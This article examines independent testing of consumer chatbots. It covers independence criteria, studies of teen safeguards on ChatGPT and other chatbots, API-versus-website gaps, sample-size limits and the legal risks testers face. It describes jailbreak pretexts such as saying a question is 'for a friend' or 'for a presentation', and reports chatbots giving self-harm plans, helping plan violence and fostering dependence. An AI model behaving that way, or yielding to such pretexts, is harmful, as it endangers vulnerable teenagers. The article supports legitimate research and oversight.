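# Independent evaluation of consumer chatbots: access, funding and the evidence outsiders need

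## What makes an evaluation of a chatbot independent?

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. People ask chatbots about homework and taxes, and also talk to them about loneliness, illness and thoughts of suicide. The companies publish claims about how their products behave in such conversations and how often such conversations happen. Independent evaluation means that someone outside the company checks those claims.

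Calls for independent evaluation come from several sources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, sets out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and counts third-party evaluation among the main tools for greater transparency. At a workshop written up by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said more bluntly that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

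### The model and the product

A chatbot is built around a language model, a large statistical program that produces text piece by piece. Users never use the model on its own. The company places hidden instructions before the user's first message to set the tone, the persona and the topics to avoid. Filters, often smaller models themselves, screen what the user writes and what the model produces, and can block a reply or replace it with a helpline number. Memory carries notes from earlier conversations into later ones, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Age checks, which range from asking for a birth date to using software that estimates age from behaviour, determine whether an account gets stricter settings. Companies update all these parts, often without changing the product's name, and run experiments in which a random share of users gets a different version.

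A test that reaches only some of these layers can overstate or understate the failure rate users face. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 5 in 100 risky prompts, and the product's filter catches four in five of those replies. A researcher who queries the model through the API, the interface for other programs, often bypasses the filter and would report a failure rate of 5 per cent, although users face 1 per cent. Now suppose the filter catches only two in five harmful replies late in long conversations. Users in those conversations face a failure rate of 3 per cent, but a researcher who sends single questions to the finished product would still report 1 per cent.

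Outside testers can also miss a riskier version of a chatbot if the company is trying it on only some users. If the company gives that version to 5 per cent of accounts at random, a tester with ten accounts has a 60 per cent chance of never encountering it. The tester would need 59 accounts for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators state what each finding covers. They would record the version, the components, the intended users, the permitted uses and anything the review left out. Nobody should apply the result to a whole model family or brand, and a new version would need a new review. A claim that a chatbot is "safe for teenagers" would have to specify which version, which settings and which teenagers. *What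 information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED Canada, the Canadian government's innovation department, has the related aim of making reports detailed enough for other evaluators to repeat the test where feasible. An unannounced update to the chatbot can prevent them from doing so, even with a detailed report.

### Who does the testing

A company's own staff know the chatbot's hidden instructions, can turn off its filters and can look at real conversations, but the company decides which of their results to release. Contractors may see some of the same material, under terms the company writes. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, classes these contractors as second parties, less independent of the provider than third-party researchers.

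The industry uses "third party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise. OpenAI also uses the term for work that outside organisations publish after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Such work can be good, but a reader who sees "independently tested" still needs to know who picked the tester and who could have withheld the report. Kalkar and colleagues observe that companies usually either invite outside evaluators or commission and pay them, and control the terms in both cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

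According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims for AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. That is close to right as a description of the claims, but it leaves out the many people who test chatbots without asking permission.

University researchers choose their own questions and answer to peer reviewers, but they are slow, so a paper may describe a version that the company has since replaced. Consumer and child-safety groups open accounts as a customer or a child would and write for parents and legislators. Many also campaign for regulation, which is relevant when reading their findings. Journalists test on a small scale, but they can obtain evidence that testing can't provide, such as leaked documents and testimony from users and former employees.

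Specialist evaluators, such as the American non-profits METR and Transluce, test AI systems, and some see models before the public does. Their field gives much of its attention to catastrophic risks and less to how a product affects a lonely user. Governments also have their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes independent evaluations as a "snapshot" and considers the science too young to certify that any system is safe. Commercial auditors sell evaluations, and Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture in 2026 to set up such a practice. An auditor working for the company it assesses is a second party on Stanford CRFM's scale, even if it works like an outsider and has a reputation as one.

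### What companies and outsiders report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the first large survey of what developers and outside evaluators publish. They gathered 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 post-release sources, 211 of them wholly third-party. They scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with too little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations.

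The two averages are not quite comparable. Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for each subject, so they included a study because it dealt with a subject such as bias. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, and gave it a zero on every subject it omitted. That difference probably explains some of the gap. The scores also measure only how detailed the reporting is, so a poorly designed test earns a 3 if its designers describe it fully.

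Individual companies have also reported less over time, which is harder to explain away. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reporting has declined similarly. In ten interviews with developers, one said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

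Outsiders cannot make up for all of the loss. Only 8 per cent of the developers' reports covered the labour behind data and moderation, and third parties hardly covered it either, because the company holds the facts. Reuel and colleagues also studied only models, not the products built around them. None of their seven topics covers age checks, memory or conversations that last for months, so the high third-party score is not evidence that outsiders have examined those parts of a chatbot well.

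### Conditions for independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence more strictly than everyday usage does. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and to publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure (computers, model access, data and funding). They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep assessing the system over time. Under this definition all three conditions are necessary, so a newspaper that can print anything but cannot rerun its test after an update is not independent, and neither is a well-equipped laboratory whose contract gives the company a veto.

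They explain why evaluators fall short in terms of power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the resources the test runs on. Access concerns the terms of use, including how long they last and whether the evaluator can renew them. Adequacy concerns how rigorous the test is and how well it fits the setting where people use the system. They then grade the independence of evaluators who run tests as none, minimal, partial or high.

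Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to twelve projects evaluating AI for African languages, institutions or users. African teams that had authority over the design but not full control of the infrastructure reached partial independence at most. In the two projects that reached high independence, a Ugandan speech-recognition study and a South African project on sentiment in text, the teams controlled both. A 2025 international exercise illustrates the difference. Staff at Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but according to the published record, the exercise's lead ran them. The lead's instruments also did the scoring. The automated scorers were least reliable in Kiswahili, the language the Kenyans had worked on, and in Telugu and Hindi.

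Twelve cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Adan and colleagues concede that their result is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Still, on their scale, evaluators are graded "partial" if they control design and publication but depend on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. Anyone who tests ChatGPT or Character.AI from outside depends on an account that the company can close, so they cannot reach "high", however large their grant, unless a law or a contract secures their access.

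A second set of criteria, AEF-1, applies to single evaluations. Stosz and colleagues wrote this standard and checklist, whose full title begins "Minimum Operating Conditions", for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. The forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, which founded and chairs the network. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, the research institute RAND and a Princeton University project among the other founding members, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

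As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 has four main requirements:

- **Access:** at minimum the evaluator can put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally can examine the model's internals.
- **Resources:** the evaluator has enough computing power to explore and refine the tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Analytic autonomy:** the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.
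- **Transparency:** the evaluator discloses the methods.

Some critics find the standard too demanding, and others find it too lax. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight evaluations in their study with an African evaluator documented every condition, and they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. They also object that organisations that already had the infrastructure did most of the drafting. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules are too weak because the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and nothing addresses an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Disclosure does little about that hope as long as the company decides whom to invite.

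The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more, at least from evaluators who work inside companies. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing these evaluators. It would also bar the evaluators from having other significant business with those companies and from receiving any reward that depends on the findings, though it does not rule out a flat fee.

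### An invented case

Three university researchers with a one-year grant might test a company's claim that its chatbot "handles teenagers safely". They could open ten accounts under the profiles of 14-year-olds and, over six weeks, hold 300 scripted conversations about self-harm, dieting and drugs.

| Condition | Set by | The team's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free judgement and publication | Adan and colleagues | Chooses the scripts, scores the replies and publishes without approval | Holds, while the accounts stay open |
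| Ability to run and repeat tests | Adan and colleagues | Can resend the scripts, but cannot tell whether the product has changed | Fails |
| Continuity over time | Adan and colleagues | Has money for one year and no right to continued access | Fails |
| Access | AEF-1 | Can ask anything, but sees no internals | Meets the minimum only |
| Resources | AEF-1 | Sets its own timetable, but has few accounts and a small staff | Doubtful |
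| Analytic autonomy | AEF-1 | Controls scope, methods and presentation | Holds |
| Transparency | AEF-1 | Can publish its scripts and scoring rules | Holds |

On paper, the team does fairly well by AEF-1 but badly by Adan and colleagues' definition, because AEF-1 covers only the current evaluation, while their definition also covers the next one. These failures limit what the team can conclude from its results. Even if none of the 300 conversations produces a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies could be as high as 1 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. That figure applies only to conversations like the scripts, and only the company knows how closely the scripts resemble what teenagers write.

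If twelve conversations go wrong instead, the team has shown that the product failed in those twelve, which is more than the company had admitted. The company can answer that it has since repaired the filter, or that the accounts did not behave like real 14-year-olds and so did not trigger the stricter settings. The team cannot check either reply.

If the company had hired the same three people, they might have had the version numbers, the filter settings and a sample of real conversations, and could have tested both replies in an afternoon. But they would have needed the company's agreement to publish their findings.

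## What can outsiders learn by testing the public product?

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, and in 2026 several groups did so on a larger scale than the invented team of three. Most examined the safeguards that companies advertise for teenagers. Such tests can show with very little data that a safeguard doesn't work as advertised. They are much weaker evidence that a product is safe, and they cannot show how often real users come to harm.

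### How testers set up a study

Testers begin by opening accounts under invented profiles. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, sets up each account for a specific age and has its staff and child-safety experts hold the conversations. To check parental controls, testers also need an account for an invented parent.

Next they write prompts. A fixed list makes results comparable between chatbots and dates, but it doesn't work for long conversations, in which each message has to respond to the last reply. For those, either a person improvises or a second language model plays the user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) used fourteen opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Kimi K2, an openly available model, continued each conversation as the user for 20 turns. Research assistants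 copied every message into ChatGPT by hand and carried the reply back. The team ran each opening on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the ordinary website, which made 56 conversations.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 each scored the replies for eight behaviours, four desirable, such as referring the user to help, and four undesirable, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. The two research assistants agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours, and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. The main results were the same whoever did the grading. That is reassuring, but a model that grades another model may share its blind spots, a problem Common Sense Media raises about its own field.

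Testers also record the date, the settings and the version name on the screen, but results can differ between tests even when the version name is the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with results that an earlier project had obtained in August on the same fourteen openings. The model showed about ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

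### ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that it turns on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to 13- to 17-year-olds. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media ran its full set of prompts in July and early August. After the launch it confirmed that its accounts had the new mode and ran the same prompts again, for a total of more than 4,000. Two rounds are better than one because any oddity in the scripts affects both, but they can't separate the new mode's effects from those of other changes OpenAI may have made to ChatGPT in the same weeks.

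ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. Other protections failed often enough that the group rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Fried (2026) obtained OpenAI's answers to the main findings for *Not safe for kids*.

| Safeguard | What the testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | No alert from more than a dozen new linked accounts, in conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
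| Crisis referrals | ChatGPT missed more than one in four cases in which testers thought a referral necessary | Larger-scale company data show more hotline information appearing for under-18s over the period |
| Age prediction | Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when the user claimed to be 13 | The system needs several signals and up to two weeks, and adds some protection meanwhile |
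| Study Hours, set by a parent | A teenager can leave the study mode by deleting a prefix | The flexibility is intentional |

A better test could settle the dispute over alerts. Common Sense Media did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what a teenager writes. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the total at two alerts in 450 prompts. But an account that is weeks old has presumably also finished linking, so OpenAI's explanation fits the same pattern. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who led the testing, answered that several of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer than the activation period. His case rests on those few accounts. A better test would link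 new accounts, wait some days and then send the same messages.

The exchange was still useful. Siegel called the activation delay "new information", and the delay matters to a parent who links an account during a crisis and expects it to work that evening.

OpenAI and the testers may both be right about crisis referrals. Suppose that in every 100 conversations that call for a referral, ChatGPT used to give 50 and now gives 70. OpenAI's data would show a large increase, and testers would still find that it missed more than one in four. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the company's data. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology firms whose products it reviews. The group says it keeps full editorial control.

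In November the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *Safety Not Found*, its own test of the same promises. It classed 41 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children as harmful, and 82 per cent when testers used simple tricks to get round refusals. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for an invented 13-year-old and that parents almost never received a notification. That agrees with Common Sense Media's result. But Newsroom America omits the number of responses and how long the accounts had been linked, so its summary doesn't settle the argument about activation.

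CCDH's earlier report, *Fake Friend* (2025), used two methods that readers often confuse. According to Commbox's *Fake friend*, researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and recorded conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused a question, they said it was "for a friend" or "for a presentation", and ChatGPT usually answered. PBS (2025) reported that Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed plan. The report's best-known figure, 638 harmful responses out of 1,200, or 53 per cent, came from the second method, which sent prompts repeatedly through the API and did not use the teenagers' accounts. The drop from 53 per cent in 2025 to 41 per cent in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the teen protections work.

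Outsiders can also use test accounts to check a company's procedures. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's form for European users. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports. A result like this depends very little on how anyone grades a chatbot's answers.

### Comparisons between chatbots

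Testers can rank products by sending each one the same scripts. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a March 2026 test in which CCDH and CNN gave ten chatbots 18 scenarios where a 13-year-old boy seemed to be planning violence. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports the extremes, with Perplexity helping every time and Meta AI in 97 per cent of responses, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 per cent. Gizmodo thought the study limited in "scope and statistical rigor". With 18 scenarios, the difference between Perplexity and Meta AI is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between those two and Claude, which refused most of the time, is too wide to be chance.

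In a more careful comparison in 2025, McBain and colleagues at RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinical experts sorted into five levels of risk. The team put each question 100 times to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming'* reports that the models' behaviour matched the experts' judgement at both ends of the scale but not in between. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions 78 per cent of the time, Claude 69 per cent and Gemini 20 per cent. Gemini's low figure is less impressive than it looks because, as McBain told the Harvard Gazette (2025), the model also tended to refuse low-risk questions.

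The team ran the test in October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared. According to 404 Media, the team also accessed at least ChatGPT and Claude through the cloud services Azure and Amazon Bedrock, rather than through the apps consumers use.

### The gap between the API and the app

In principle, a researcher could measure how far API results carry over to the finished product and correct for the difference. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent the same questions from nine standard tests to each chatbot's website and to the closest matching API model within seconds of each other, and repeated everything five times. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search.

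Models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, but some differences were much larger. One of the nine tests measures sycophancy by describing a quarrel from each side in turn and checking whether the model agrees with the writer both times. On that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than on the website. A researcher with only API access would therefore have found it much less sycophantic than it was for people using the website.

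Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by adding hidden instructions that had leaked or circulated publicly. For the five models they could try this on, the average size of the gap fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They can't rule out that the companies serve slightly different models on the website and through the API, which would account for some of the difference, but the cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust an API test.

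The gap between API and website results doesn't have a consistent direction. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the website was slightly worse. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim, found that Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same both ways in November 2025, at 74.8 and 71.7. In a later round the API score stayed at 75 but the web score was mostly zero, so no fixed correction would work for both rounds.

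Researchers still use the API because it's cheap and fast. Testing the app means copying text by hand or automating a browser, which the company's terms may forbid.

### How much a clean result rules out

The invented team's 300 clean conversations left room for a failure rate of 1 per cent. The rule behind that figure is easy to derive. If each conversation goes wrong with probability *p*, and the conversations are independent, the chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

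(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Clean conversations | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so a million risky conversations is plausible. Running 2,000 tests is also a lot of work. Wang and colleagues asked 150 questions every three hours on the chatbots' websites. At that pace, 2,000 single questions would take 40 hours. If each test were a 20-turn conversation, Kirgis and colleagues' assistants would have had to copy 40,000 messages into ChatGPT and 40,000 replies out.

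The same formula applies when testers find that a safeguard fails to act. If alerts reached parents in more than 22 per cent of crises, the chance that twelve independent accounts would all produce no alert would be below 5 per cent. The dozen or so accounts on which Common Sense Media saw no alert would therefore be enough to show that alerts on new accounts usually fail, provided that the accounts were independent. OpenAI in effect objects that they were not. If the links were still inactive, a single cause blocked all the alerts, and the accounts together count as one observation.

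Repeated runs of a prompt have this weakness too. McBain and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each chatbot, but to only 30 questions. McBain told the Harvard Gazette that ChatGPT answered a question about which type of poison has the highest rate of completed suicide 100 times out of 100. Answers after the first few added almost no information, and none helped to predict how ChatGPT would respond to a different question. Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same question on a chatbot's website gave the same result, right or wrong, 94.8 per cent of the time. They calculated the margin of error for that figure using the questions, not the runs, as the sample.

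By a standard formula, *k* prompts run *m* times each carry about as much information as *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent conversations, where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If *r* were 0.9, McBain and colleagues' 3,000 answers would carry about as much information as 33 independent conversations. The upper bound on the failure rate of a chatbot that passed all 3,000 would then be roughly 9 per cent, compared with the 0.1 per cent that the 3/*n* rule gives if all the answers are treated as independent.

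Reruns are still worth doing because they can reveal rare failures. If a prompt produces a dangerous reply one time in 50, a tester who sends it once will almost certainly miss the problem, but one who sends it 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it.

### Do scripted prompts resemble real use?

Companies often respond to a bad result by saying the test was unrealistic. OpenAI, for example, said Common Sense Media's testing did not reflect "how ChatGPT's teen safeguards work in practice". Whether that is a good answer depends on what the testers claim.

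Test accounts provide limited evidence about a safeguard that relies on something they lack. OpenAI estimates age from the account's age, the user's active hours, how they use the product, what they talk about and the age they give. A real 13-year-old might have asked for help with fractions every weekday at four o'clock for a year, and a test account has no such history. Common Sense Media showed that telling ChatGPT one is 13 does not trigger the teen mode over many days of use, but this does not provide an estimate of how many real teenagers the system misses. CCDH's 82 per cent figure has a similar limit, because it applies to children who try to get round a refusal, and nobody outside the company knows how many do.

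A company can't easily dismiss a bad test result when it has made a flat promise. OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers. In one test reported by NPR, the user wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, and the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." A lonely teenager could easily write that message, and one such reply is enough to show that the rule does not always hold. It also takes little cunning to say that a question is for a school presentation.

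Unrealistic tests can also make a product look better than it is. Kirgis and colleagues stopped after 20 turns and did not test memory, though many people talk to ChatGPT for far longer and come back the next day. In their tests, ChatGPT-4o referred users to help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 seldom did so at first and did so most often near the end. A test of five messages could have favoured the older model, although the newer one was more likely to suggest help once the user had become more delusional.

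Even with perfectly realistic prompts, a public test cannot show how often harm occurs. The number of bad replies that teenagers receive is the number of risky conversations they have multiplied by the share that go wrong, and a public test can estimate only the share. If 41 per cent of risky conversations go wrong, a million teenage conversations would contain 410 bad replies if one in 1,000 is risky, but about four if one in 100,000 is. Testers using invented teenagers also cannot estimate how many bad replies lead to an injury, because their study includes no real teenagers who could be hurt.

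## What risks do researchers run when they test without permission?

A researcher who poses as a 13-year-old, or coaxes a chatbot into giving advice on self-harm, usually breaks rules that every user accepts when opening an account. The company can close the account, as several have done to researchers, and in principle it can sue. Researchers also risk liability, some of it criminal, under American laws on computer fraud and copyright. Legal action is less likely than losing an account, but the threat still affects what people choose to test.

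### Account suspension

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. They give few details, to protect the researchers' anonymity, but one of the authors, the artist Reid Southen, had already described his case publicly. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had written that image generators such as Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him, then banned the two accounts he opened to finish the work, and kept the subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues say that such losses soon reach hundreds of dollars, and that companies also block credit cards and email addresses.

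The threat of suspension can lead researchers to leave a product out of a study. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) discusses a team that tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, on chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without incident. The team left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of the main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension, so the study provides less evidence about Ernie than about the others.

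People who test safeguards for teenagers can lose an account's history as well as a subscription. Some safeguards, such as ChatGPT's alerts to parents, may depend on that history, and a tester who loses an old account has to build it up again. Testers may also be unable to appeal. Among seven developers, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules.

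### Breach of the terms of service

A company's terms of service make its usage policy part of the contract with the user. These policies typically ban attempts to bypass safeguards or to produce hateful, abusive or misleading content, with no clear exception for people testing whether the safeguards work. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), researchers may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. Testers who register accounts under a false age probably breach the contract that way too.

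Enforcement varies by company. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Midjourney, however, warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". After Southen reported his first results, Midjourney also threatened legal action against anyone who used its service to try to violate intellectual property rights.

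Longpre and colleagues describe a case in which an AI company cited testing in its legal defence, but no lawsuit over testing itself. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. People who study social media have had more trouble. Facebook shut out New York University's Ad Observatory in 2021, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them.

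Fear also changes how researchers study AI. Colleagues told Longpre's team that they waited for someone else to go first, chose milder subjects, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Some shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may also worry about their chances of a job at the companies they test. These accounts come from informal conversations, mostly with people who went ahead despite the risks, so they can't show how much research never happened.

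### Computer-fraud law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. Testers' legal risk depends largely on whether breaking the terms of service makes their access unauthorised.

Courts have mostly moved away from that reading. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that academics who planned to open fake accounts on job sites to look for discrimination would not violate the Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person entitled to use a database does not exceed authorised access by using it for a forbidden purpose. It left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can limit access. Neither case involved AI. A tester who returns under a new name after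 a ban is probably in a weaker position than the academics, because the company has told that person to stay out.

Longpre and colleagues say that security researchers have faced action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they give no example of an AI company suing a tester under it. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge "good-faith security research", which it defined as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability in a way designed to avoid harm. That definition may not cover testing whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to starve herself, which is a serious fault but not obviously a security flaw.

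Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting software flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the Justice Department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy agrees that tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic output may fall outside the existing protections. Even where the policy applies, it guides only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

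### Copyright law and technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Copyright probably covers some of the software in a chatbot, so researchers feared that bypassing its safeguards might be illegal. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions. In the 2024 round, a petitioner requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked the Office to widen it to research on "trustworthiness", including discrimination and harmful output.

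The Office recommended refusal, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) confirms that the Librarian followed its recommendations in full. But the reasons for the refusal were largely good news for testers. The Office thought the research valuable and probably non-infringing. It also concluded that section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the techniques researchers had described:

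- Opening a new account after a ban: a login is a typical access control, and breaking into one could violate the law. But most district courts have held that a person who enters valid login details circumvents nothing, even without permission to use them.
- Getting round rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time: a program that waits longer between requests is complying with the limit. Switching internet addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, though the Office had little evidence about it.
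- Writing jailbreak prompts: a safeguard is unlike a lock that needs a key, because a nearly endless variety of prompts gets past it. Nothing indicated that the system processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt.
- Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data: this can weaken the model's safeguards, but it can do so by accident too, so those safeguards are unlikely to count as effective access controls.

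The Office added that it was not endorsing people who open new accounts in breach of the terms. It found no sign that companies had used section 1201 to deter testers, and noted that Midjourney had made no such claim against Southen. It thought the obstacle to research was the companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change. In support, it quoted Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. It also thought an exemption might do harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal.

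The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another federal agency, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Office about new accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. It thought that researchers do circumvent a technical measure when they use a prompt to extract hidden instructions that a model was trained to withhold. The disagreement matters to anyone who, like Wang and colleagues, needs a chatbot's hidden instructions to reproduce its behaviour through the API.

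The Office's reading should help a researcher who receives a legal threat, but the Office called the record behind it thin, and a court could disagree. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security is probably still illegal. Another round of rulemaking has begun, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on ten classes of proposed exemptions. Later rounds of comments run until March 2027.

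### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or block their access. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would take no legal action over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy, meaning its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under computer-fraud law, make no claim under the copyright act for bypassing technical measures, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed the company to be the only judge of good faith, which the proposal would rule out.

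The technical part covers accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. It would arrange independent and timely review of research proposals, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore wrongly suspended accounts.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to decide which researchers get access. Universities, non-profits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources, could approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would give them access through its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social-media data. A company that wants to keep control of approval could instead run an open appeals process, with published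 criteria, a deadline for replies and reasons for each decision.

Researchers would have duties in return:

- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users;
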